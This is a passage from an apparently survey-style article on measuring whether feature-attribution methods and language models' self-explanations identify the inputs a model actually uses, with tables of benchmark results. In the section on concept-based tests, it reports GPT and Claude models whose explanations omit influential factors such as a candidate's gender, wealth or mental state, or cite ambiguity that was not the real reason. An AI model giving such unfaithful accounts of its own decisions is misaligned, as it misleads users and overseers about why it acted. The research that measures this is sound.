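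The datasets were film-review excerpts averaging 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of which were toxic. Besides BERT, the researchers tested an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one marker determines the label. In the second, the marker determines the label only if another invented word, the context word, is also present. In the third, both markers are present and the label depends on which comes first. To discourage the models from learning only half of a two-word rule, the researchers planted single invented words in some ordinary texts without changing the labels.

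These are the precision scores for the full film reviews:

| Explainer | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, marker and context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one marker | BERT, marker and context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
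| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Random choice would score about 0.01 at most on texts this long. All four explainers found a single marker in the LSTM, so the simplest rule hardly distinguishes them, but the two-word rules do. For BERT, gradient size scored highest or within 0.01 of the highest in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, it was often the worst, and the best explainer also changed with the rule.

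Settings mattered as much as the choice of explainer. When the researchers averaged BERT's gradients instead of taking their size, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. They think this explains why another team found single markers only 12 to 13 percent of the time. The precision of integrated gradients depended on the baseline. For one marker in the full reviews, it was 0.99 on BERT with mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens.

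A precision of 0.5 on a two-word rule often means the explainer found one planted word and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how many top-ranked tokens it takes to include both. On the toxicity data, two ways of using the LSTM's gradients had similar precision for ordered pairs, 0.56 and 0.60, but the first needed 13 tokens on average and the second 21.

Such a score might even be correct, because every text in the checking set contained the complete rule, so a model that used the marker and ignored the context word would also have passed. The planted words in ordinary texts make this less likely, but testing the model on texts with a marker and no context word would be more direct. This is more of a concern for the LSTM than for BERT, because BERT's gradients pick out both words, which would be hard to explain if BERT used only one.

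### Staining the data

Invented words make a clean but unnatural test. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) used ordinary words instead. They picked two words at random, found every training review that contained both, and gave all of those reviews whichever label was less common among them. They continued only if the trained model followed this rule in at least 90 percent of such reviews. They then measured each explainer's recall of the two words among its top k words, for k from one to five.

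They compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method like the one in the original test of LIME. The greedy method was usually best or close to best on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, but again did poorly on single decision trees.

Because ordinary words are correlated, a model may learn to use a word that often appears with a staining word instead of the staining word itself. Sippy and colleagues argue that this penalizes all explainers equally, and that repeating the test with new words makes an unfair ranking increasingly unlikely. Their calculation treats each explainer's choice between two correlated words as a coin toss. But an explainer that reflected the data and ignored the model would name the staining word more often than a faithful one, and repetition wouldn't remove that advantage. For logistic regressions and decision trees, the models' own most important words always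 included the staining words. That is reassuring for those models, but neural networks can't be checked in the same way.

### Models that select their words

A planted word gives a reference set of inputs the model uses. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019), Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues looked instead for inputs the model does not use. Their neural network predicts ratings from beer reviews. Its first part selects some of the words, and its second calculates the rating from those words alone.

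An unselected word can still matter, because the first part reads the whole review. For example, the first part might select only "very" from "very good" and only "not" from "not good", and the second part might turn "very" into a rating of 1 and "not" into 0.1. Then "good" affects the rating without reaching the second part. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. To exclude it, they fed the selected words back in as a complete review and kept the case only if the model selected all of them again. In the cases they kept, the rating was the same with and without the other words.

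Their proof that the unselected words in these cases had no influence has a gap, because removing all those words at once can hide effects that cancel out. For example, a model might select only "good" in a review with a double negative, and still select only "good" after both negatives are removed, even though removing just one would change the rating.

The researchers called a selected word clearly relevant if removing it changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A review usually had one or two such words. The researchers did not judge the other selected words, so an explainer lost points only for ranking an unselected word too high. This caution meant excluding between 77 and 88 percent of the reviews, because they had a possible handshake or no clearly relevant word.

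Besides LIME and SHAP, the test included L2X, which learns to choose a fixed number of words that carry the most information about the output. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of reviews where the explainer ranked an unselected word first. The second is the percentage where it ranked any unselected word above a clearly relevant one.

| Explainer | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
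| LIME | 4.2, 24.4 | 14.8, 32.1 | 2.9, 13.9 |
| SHAP | 4.7, 16.8 | 4.2, 13.5 | 2.7, 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6, 28.9 | 13.0, 31.6 | 12.8, 29.8 |

All three did far better than chance, which is low because most of the words in a review are unselected. L2X may have done worse because its number of words was fixed. The researchers set it to the average number that human annotators had highlighted, which was 13 to 23 depending on the aspect of the beer.

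Some of LIME's and SHAP's errors may come from a different definition of importance. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7 because of "nice". SHAP gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, since "good" would have counted if "nice" had been missing. These values are correct as averages over altered reviews, but they give credit to "good", which played no part in the rule the model applied to this review. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that develops the test further, warns that word-selecting models have limitations as testbeds.

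### Why words marked by people measure plausibility

It is much easier to ask people to mark the words that justify a label. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and others published in 2020, collects these markings for several language tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that even explainers that score well on tests of the model's behavior often miss the words people marked.

An explanation can have little overlap with the words a person marks and still be right about the model. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT learned to largely ignore the text of film reviews that contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person would probably mark the complaints about the plot, so an explanation that correctly named only the rating would have no overlap with those words.

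The beer reviews show the opposite error. In one review, the only clearly relevant word for the palate rating was "gorgeous", which sounds like a comment on the beer's looks. L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first and left "gorgeous" out of its top 13. Camburu and colleagues observe that a human judge who assumed the model was sensible might well have accepted this explanation.

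Sun and colleagues treat agreement with human markings as a sign of plausibility and measure faithfulness separately. They measure agreement with average precision, which avoids choosing k, the number of top-ranked words to compare. It averages the precision at each position where a marked word occurs. If people marked two words and the explanation ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth, so the score is 0.75. On two datasets about whether one text supports another, explanations made of pairs of phrases agreed better with people than explanations made of single tokens, but single tokens did better when the researchers deleted the named words to see whether the output changed.

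Even a reference set built without human judgment may not match the words the model uses. *GECOBench* (2024) takes its relevant words from the way its developers constructed the texts, which differ in the gender of the people they describe. BERT already had gender biases from its earlier training, and retraining parts of it improved the explanations' scores. Some of what counted as errors before the retraining may have accurately described a biased model.

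### The dispute over attention

Many language models calculate attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token as it processes a text. The weights are positive and sum to one, which makes them convenient to use as attributions. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this use, partly because the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word.

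This part of their case compares one explainer with another. Sippy and colleagues object that such a comparison is uninformative unless the second explainer is already known to be faithful. The weak correlation could mean that attention was wrong, that gradients were wrong, or that they measured different things, and even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that attention was right.

Jain and Wallace also found quite different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted afterwards are not ones the model would have produced. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Their reply is about what counts as an explanation, which can't be settled with an overlap score. A known reference set can help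 answer the narrower question of whether attention picks out the inputs a model uses.

### Known references for large language models

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) put the reference into the prompt as one decisive example. They gave six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, ten worked examples and a question. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling. Only one example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The researchers trained the models to solve these tasks and kept only the correct answers. They then added up the attributions within each example and checked whether the decisive one ranked first, which would happen 10 percent of the time by chance.

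Removing each example in turn and measuring the effect worked best overall. Gradient size usually did better than integrated gradients, and attention weights generally failed. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so a method that works on a small model may not work on a larger one.

The reference set is uncertain because the model may not always need the decisive example. One task asked for either the letter at a fixed position or the odd one out. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B answered correctly 98 percent of the time when the rule was position, but only 0.5 percent of the time when it was the odd one out. It evidently used the position rule by default, so it didn't need the decisive example in about half the prompts. The removal method ranked that example first in 56 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent in the task about adding letters, where the default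 was weaker. The default rule cannot fully explain the lower score, because removal ranked the decisive example first only 51 percent of the time in another task with a fairly weak default.

Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on them. One name always appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. Although the names appeared in only 0.3 percent of the training reviews, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84 to 54 percent. A name with this partial effect is more realistic than a marker that fixes the label every time, but it often wasn't decisive. The researchers therefore compared the attributions of the planted name with those of a random name in the same 1,000 reviews. LIME and the researchers' own explainer separated the two best, and integrated gradients did less well. The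 researchers had designed their explainer after studying how GPT-2 processed the planted names, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

The largest recent comparison comes from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*. They tested seven explainers on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using prompts in which a few sentences assign values to a key and the rest is distraction. The model has to report the values. The score is the percentage of tokens in the relevant sentences that an explainer ranks in its top 10 percent. The table shows three of the seven:

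| Values to find | Perturbation | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.5 | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 25.2 |

A random ranking would average about 10 percent, so perturbation, which alters the input, does no better than chance with eight values. DeltaTrace, the researchers' own method, compares the probability the model gives its response with and without the text, then traces the difference back through the network to individual tokens.

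Even DeltaTrace missed most of the evidence when there were eight values, but low scores don't always mean bad explanations. If the relevant sentences fill more than a tenth of the prompt, no ranking can recover them all. The score also counts every token in those sentences, so an explainer that named only the key and the number would score lower for leaving out words the model may not have needed.

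Researchers more often judge explainers for large language models by altering the named tokens and checking how the output changes, as in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). Liang and colleagues used both kinds of test, which could rank explainers differently. When the model had to look up eight different keys, DeltaTrace recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace, but FlashTrace had the better deletion score.

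*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out a further difficulty with large language models, which may ignore the text they receive and answer from internal knowledge. If someone gives a model an article about France and asks for the capital, the sentence that names Paris may have played no part in the answer. Arbitrary values avoid this problem because the model can't know them without reading the prompt.

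## Can overlap be measured when a language model explains itself in words?

A language model can also explain its own answer in a few sentences. Such an explanation has no attributions to rank, and it may not repeat any input word for word. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. In one explanation, the model wrote that the job involves problem-solving, a skill that the question mentioned only for the woman. To calculate an overlap, someone first has to decide which inputs this explanation presents as important.

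Researchers have tried asking the model to list important words, tracing which words influenced the explanation's text, and identifying the concepts the explanation mentions.

### Asking the model for a list

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to score the importance of every word from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with those from LIME and occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. Every pair of methods disagreed strongly on the measures that Krishna and colleagues had devised.

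This is weak evidence against ChatGPT's scores, because the reference was poor. The researchers could not see ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used the confidence it wrote next to its label, which was usually a round number. Removing "greatest" from "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies" lowered the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, but then removing "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" did not change it. When ChatGPT gave its scores before the label, 82.6 percent of words had an occlusion value of exactly zero. The average sentence had 18.2 words, so occlusion could rank only about three of them.

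The prompt defined ChatGPT's scores from −1 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive, so a score could be right about a word's tone without measuring the word's influence on the label. When the prompt included example scores, ChatGPT copied some of them. It gave "great" 0.825 and "the" 0.033, the same scores those words had in the examples, even though the examples were different sentences.

Asking for scores also changed the answers. ChatGPT labeled 92 percent of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label, 88 percent when the scores came after the label and 85 percent when they came before. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites this effect as one reason that tests that alter the input do not suit self-explanations. Huang and colleagues used the same prompt for LIME and occlusion as for the scores, so their reference describes ChatGPT while it is explaining itself and may not describe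 it when it only answers.

Later studies of other models also give reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to extract the important parts of a text. The parts they chose correlated highly with human judgement but did not always describe the model's decision fully and accurately. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records refer to the same thing. It found relatively weak faithfulness in their explanations, and none of the three models it examined more closely used a proper attribution procedure to produce its scores.

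One response is to train models to give better lists. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to find the most influential word in each text, then trains the model on explanations that name that word. The goal is only to make explanations more faithful than the model's original ones. The training explanations can be no more accurate than the attribution method, so a model may learn to repeat that method's mistakes.

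### Feature importance agreement

Most users ask for an explanation in ordinary sentences, and researchers can study such explanations without asking for a list. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested whether the inputs that matter to a model's answer also matter to its explanation, which they call feature importance agreement. They trained T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, to produce an answer and an explanation together. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

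They first used gradients to give each input token two attributions, one for the answer and one for the explanation. They then masked the 10, 20 or 30 percent of tokens that mattered most to the answer, retrained the model on the masked texts and measured how much its explanations deteriorated. For comparison, they also retrained it with random tokens masked. They repeated the test, masking the tokens that mattered most to the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers. In both tests, masking the important tokens hurt performance more than masking random ones.

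The answer and the explanation therefore depended on some of the same tokens, but the test doesn't show how many. Masking random tokens is an easy baseline to beat, because nouns and verbs probably matter more than punctuation to almost any task. Two outputs with little else in common could therefore pass the test.

Measuring the damage to explanations was also difficult. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored explanations by how much they helped another model answer correctly. On one set of commonsense questions, T5's explanations lowered that model's accuracy by 6.21 percentage points even before any masking. As masking made the explanations worse, the score first fell further, then rose towards zero, probably because the other model began to ignore them. The researchers therefore treated a lower score as worse before this turning point and a higher score as worse after it.

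### CC-SHAP

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) criticises the loosely defined thresholds in this earlier work. Its measure, CC-SHAP, compares the two sets of attributions directly and needs no retraining.

The measure starts with the SHAP value φⱼ of each input token j for each token the model writes. It divides these values by the sum of their absolute values, giving rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that each output token has the same total weight. It then averages the ratios over the tokens of the answer to get a list p, and over those of the explanation to get a list e. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, Σpⱼeⱼ / (√Σpⱼ² × √Σeⱼ²). It is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

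Suppose someone asks a model whether rain will stop tonight's match, and it answers "Yes" and explains "Pitches flood". For simplicity, only three input words count and every word is one token:

| Output word | SHAP values for "rain", "match", "tonight" | Ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30, 0.15, −0.05 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 |
| Pitches | 0.01, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| flood | 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

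The ratios for the explanation average 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and their cosine similarity with the answer's ratios is 0.68. This score depends partly on giving every output word equal weight. The inputs influenced "flood" twice as much as "Pitches", and adding up the raw SHAP values before dividing would raise the score to 0.77. In a long explanation, many words follow from grammar and the words just before them, so equal weighting can magnify very small influences. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for the most extreme cases.

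They tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. These are the average scores for explanations written after the answer, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

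GPT-2, the eleventh model, scored 0.05. Chat versions usually scored higher, except for Falcon 40B, but no score was high. For explanations written after the answer, the best average across all five tasks was 0.26.

It is unclear how much of this reflects the explanations. Six of the 11 models answered no more accurately than chance on the task in the table. The SHAP values were also rough estimates, because for a prompt of p tokens the researchers sampled only 2p + 1 of the 2^p combinations. Random errors in two lists generally pull their cosine similarity towards zero. The average scores changed little when the researchers repeated the test, but an average over 100 examples can be stable even if the individual scores are not.

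### Does the score depend on the explainer?

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. To study more examples, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced SHAP with LIME and a version of integrated gradients. They collected over 85,000 answers from two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, and had the models write five explanations for each answer. They compared attributions using both cosine similarity and rank correlation. These are the results for the larger model on one set of commonsense questions:

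| Explainer and measure | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| LIME, rank correlation | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 |
| Integrated gradients, cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients, rank correlation | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 |

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates the best explanations from the worst more clearly. But the best and worst of five explanations will differ on any noisy measure. If a prompt had about 75 tokens and the rankings were random, the rank correlations of the best and worst explanations would differ by about 0.27 on average, the same as the gap for LIME. Admoni and colleagues do give an example where the difference is meaningful. When the model was asked about sailing, its best-scoring explanation was that wind fills the sails, while its worst emphasized calm seas.

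A more serious difficulty is that LIME and integrated gradients picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20 percent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 percent. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as much on average. The explanation rated most consistent with the model's answer therefore seems to depend on the attribution method used.

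Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer their highest-scoring explanations to their lowest-scoring ones. With LIME, this raised the larger model's mean rank correlation on the same questions from 0.182 to 0.206. The gains carried over to other sets of questions but largely disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different explainer.

### Consistent explanations can still be false

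Feature importance agreement and CC-SHAP both measure which inputs influenced the explanation, but they don't check what it says about those inputs. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because she is 24, then writes, "Her age played no part in the decision." Her age could strongly influence both the decision and the explanation, so the score could be high although the explanation is false.

Parcalabescu and Frank make a similar objection to their own measure. They say CC-SHAP measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, and they regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is clearly not sufficient, but it may not be necessary either. A good explanation may discuss why the rejected options were wrong, and so draw on input words that had little effect on the answer. It could then get a low score without misreporting anything.

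In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested whether CC-SHAP scores faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

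For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP rated the faithful one higher in 55.4 percent of fact-checking cases with Qwen2.5-7B and 54.0 percent with Gemma-2-9B. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On questions that required several reasoning steps, the figures were 47.5 and 56.0 percent. On analogies they were 34.5 and 89.8 percent, but the false facts had often failed to change the model as intended, so these two results are weak evidence about CC-SHAP.

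When Zaman and Srivastava wrote the false facts into Qwen's weights instead of the prompt, the fact-checking result was similar, at 54.1 percent. The two explanations then differed only over a fact that was not in the input, and comparing input words can hardly detect such a difference.

### Comparing concepts

Matton and colleagues instead compare the concepts mentioned in explanations, such as the candidates' ages, with the concepts that change the answer. They use concepts because an explanation can refer to one without repeating the words of the question.

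In the nurse example, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

The researchers measure a concept's effect by how much the distribution of answers shifts when they alter the concept. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where q is the probability of each answer to the original question and p is its probability after the change. For the swap, this is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If there are several possible changes, they average the results. They then calculate the rate at which explanations present the concept as an influence, which was zero for gender. A question's faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between effect and this rate across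 all its concepts.

GPT-4o did most of the work of listing the concepts, rewriting the questions and judging what each explanation mentioned. The researchers collected 50 responses to each question and used a statistical model that pools information from similar questions. They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90 percent credible intervals:

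| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues say GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. Newer work doesn't settle whether better models explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting what it would do. The benefit grew with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones.

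### What a single score can hide

One of the social bias questions describes a rich man and a low-income man who have signed up to help with a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. "Undetermined" is one of the options. Each cell gives the concept's effect on the answer, then the share of explanations that mention it as an influence:

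| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

One can turn these figures into sets by counting a concept as important if its effect is at least 0.1, and as named if at least half the explanations mention it. GPT-3.5's explanations then name only one of its two important concepts, leaving out wealth, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. GPT-4o's explanations name only what the men were doing, while its answer depends on their wealth, so the overlap is zero. Claude's answer hardly depends on any of the concepts, and their effects are identical to two decimal places, so its score of 0.45 must come from tiny differences or from information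 pooled from other questions.

The correlation also doesn't show how serious an omission is. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it almost never mentioned wealth, and swapping the men's wealth more than doubled the probability that it would call the man asking for help incompetent.

All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the two GPT models explained that it was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity cannot have been the whole reason for their original answer. The researchers suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

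Medical explanations had similar gaps. For a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's choice of treatment depended most on her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned her mental state. At least 96 percent of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

Parcalabescu and Frank classify an earlier version of this work as another test of self-consistency, because it doesn't examine the model's internal calculation. When the goal is to measure overlap, that objection is weaker here than against CC-SHAP. If changing a candidate's gender changes the answer, the answer depends on gender, whatever happens inside the model. An explanation that leaves gender out omits an important input. The test still cannot show whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning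 steps correctly.

### Which changes count

The reference still depends on how the researchers alter the question. Matton and colleagues change one concept and hold the others fixed, and they acknowledge that this can fail when concepts are correlated.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, generates texts from a causal model in which some concepts influence others, so changing one concept also changes those it affects. In a job application, for example, changing a candidate's education might also change her work history. Education could therefore have a large effect in such a benchmark and a small one when everything else stays fixed. An explanation that named only work history would lose points in the benchmark but could be right when education is changed alone.

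*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler change, inserting something into the prompt and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if and only if it changed the decision. The paper rewards models for meeting this standard during training. The reward stands in for a measure that Siegel and others had proposed, the correlation over a whole dataset between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation.

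Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and five of the other 80. Precision and recall are both 0.75, and the correlation is 0.69. A model that mentioned every insertion would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, and the correlation would be undefined. Unlike a planted word that fixes the label, an insertion can have no effect, so this test can detect false positives as well as omissions. But it covers only the inserted material, so explanations could score well while misreporting the influence of the rest of the prompt.

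## How is overlap measured for pixels in an image?

A single pixel means almost nothing, so for images the reference set is usually a region, such as the pixels that show a dog. The explanation is a map that gives every pixel an attribution. Each pixel in a color image has three values, for red, green and blue, so the evaluator must combine their three attributions into one before comparing the map with the region.

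### Measures for regions

The pointing game counts a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the region. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to test how well maps locate objects. Intersection over union compares the region with all the pixels whose attributions exceed a threshold. The same change can affect the two measures very differently. When Baniecki and colleagues moved their chest X-ray network's highlights outside the radiologists' outlines, the hit rate for atelectasis fell by almost three quarters, but intersection over union fell only from 0.08 to 0.07.

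Intersection over union favors maps that fill the region, although a network may recognize a dog by its head alone. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) therefore proposed two other measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the attribution inside the region divided by the attribution in the whole image. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K pixels with the highest attributions that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. It is the same as feature agreement with k set to the size of the reference set.

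A map must match the object's outline to get a perfect rank accuracy, although Arras and colleagues say that neither measure requires this. Suppose a map puts all its attribution on the dog's head, which makes up a quarter of the dog. Its mass accuracy is 1, but its rank accuracy is only a little above 0.25 if the dog is small and the order of the other pixels is arbitrary.

All these scores depend on how much of the image the region covers. For an image of 100 pixels, a random map would on average get these scores:

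| Measure | Region of 4 pixels | Region of 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union, with as many random pixels as the region has | 0.02 | 0.25 |

A mass accuracy of 0.40 is ten times the chance level for the small region and no better than chance for the large one. Two obvious ways to adjust for region size can rank maps differently. Suppose one map has 0.20 of its attribution in the small region and another has 0.60 in the large one. Dividing by the region's share of the image gives 5 and 1.5, which favors the first map. The usual correction for chance gives 0.17 and 0.33, which favors the second. The ratio measures how strongly a map concentrates on the region, while the corrected score measures how close the map comes to having all its attribution there.

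For photographs, a random map is too weak a baseline, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. Always pointing at the center scores 69.5 percent in the pointing game on VOC07, a standard collection of photographs, and 27.7 percent on COCO, another collection. On the difficult images, it scores 42.6 percent for VOC07 and 19.4 percent for COCO.

### Why an object's outline is not a reference set

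Researchers often use the object's outline as the region because many collections of photographs come with outlines. But the network may rely on the background, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. A map that highlighted only the snow would then have a mass accuracy of zero, even though it correctly showed what the classifier used. Arras and colleagues cite other networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that wrongly detect a herd of sheep in a lush hilly landscape.

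Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, list the belief in one true explanation among the field's fallacies. They say that some decisions have several equally valid explanations, and that for some problems nobody can construct a correct mask. They accept comparisons between explanations and masks in highly controlled settings such as CLEVR-XAI, which Samek helped to build.

CLEVR-XAI makes the background uninformative. Its computer-generated scenes contain three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface, and a network has to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" In the simple version, each question concerns one object, and that object is the region the map should highlight, so a map that highlights every object scores poorly. The network answered 98.2 percent of these questions correctly.

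These are the average mass accuracies for some of the explainers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by a modified gradient. Large targets have more than 1,000 pixels.

| Explainer | All targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
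| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Plain gradients score much lower than integrated gradients overall but slightly higher on large targets, so the ranking depends on which objects are in the test. Arras and colleagues attribute the higher scores on large targets to easier questions, because other objects hide less of the target. Chance scores are also higher for large targets, but one object covers so little of the scene that chance probably explains only a small part of the rise from 0.49 to 0.82.

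The scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose each explainer's settings based on its results on this same test. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 with a black image as the baseline, which is the baseline its inventors chose.

Even in these scenes, the reference set is an assumption. The network has to find the sphere among other objects and might do so partly by ruling them out. To check, the researchers looked separately at questions about color, because only the target shows the answer. The scores of the three best explainers rose by at most 0.02. The researchers take this as confirmation that the network mainly uses the target for every type of question, but that inference relies on the explainers they were testing.

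### Pasted objects and grids

Other designs try to make the region depend on the network. BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim published in 2019, pastes objects from one collection of photographs onto scenes from another. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, every image has one label for the object and one for the scene, and a faithful explanation should highlight different regions for the two tasks. The pasted object should therefore receive more attribution when the network's task is to name the object than when it is to name the scene. An explainer that ignored the network would fail because it would produce the same map for both tasks.

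Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise two objections to this kind of test. First, if an object always appears with a certain scene, the scene alone would be enough for a network to classify it, so the network may not rely on the object as one might expect. Second, a network could recognise an object from the pixels around it. For example, a scene with a dog-shaped gap in it still shows that there is a dog.

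Zhou and colleagues also examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Adebayo and others, who developed the dataset, had found that a network could reach high accuracy from the background alone, so they used the background as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

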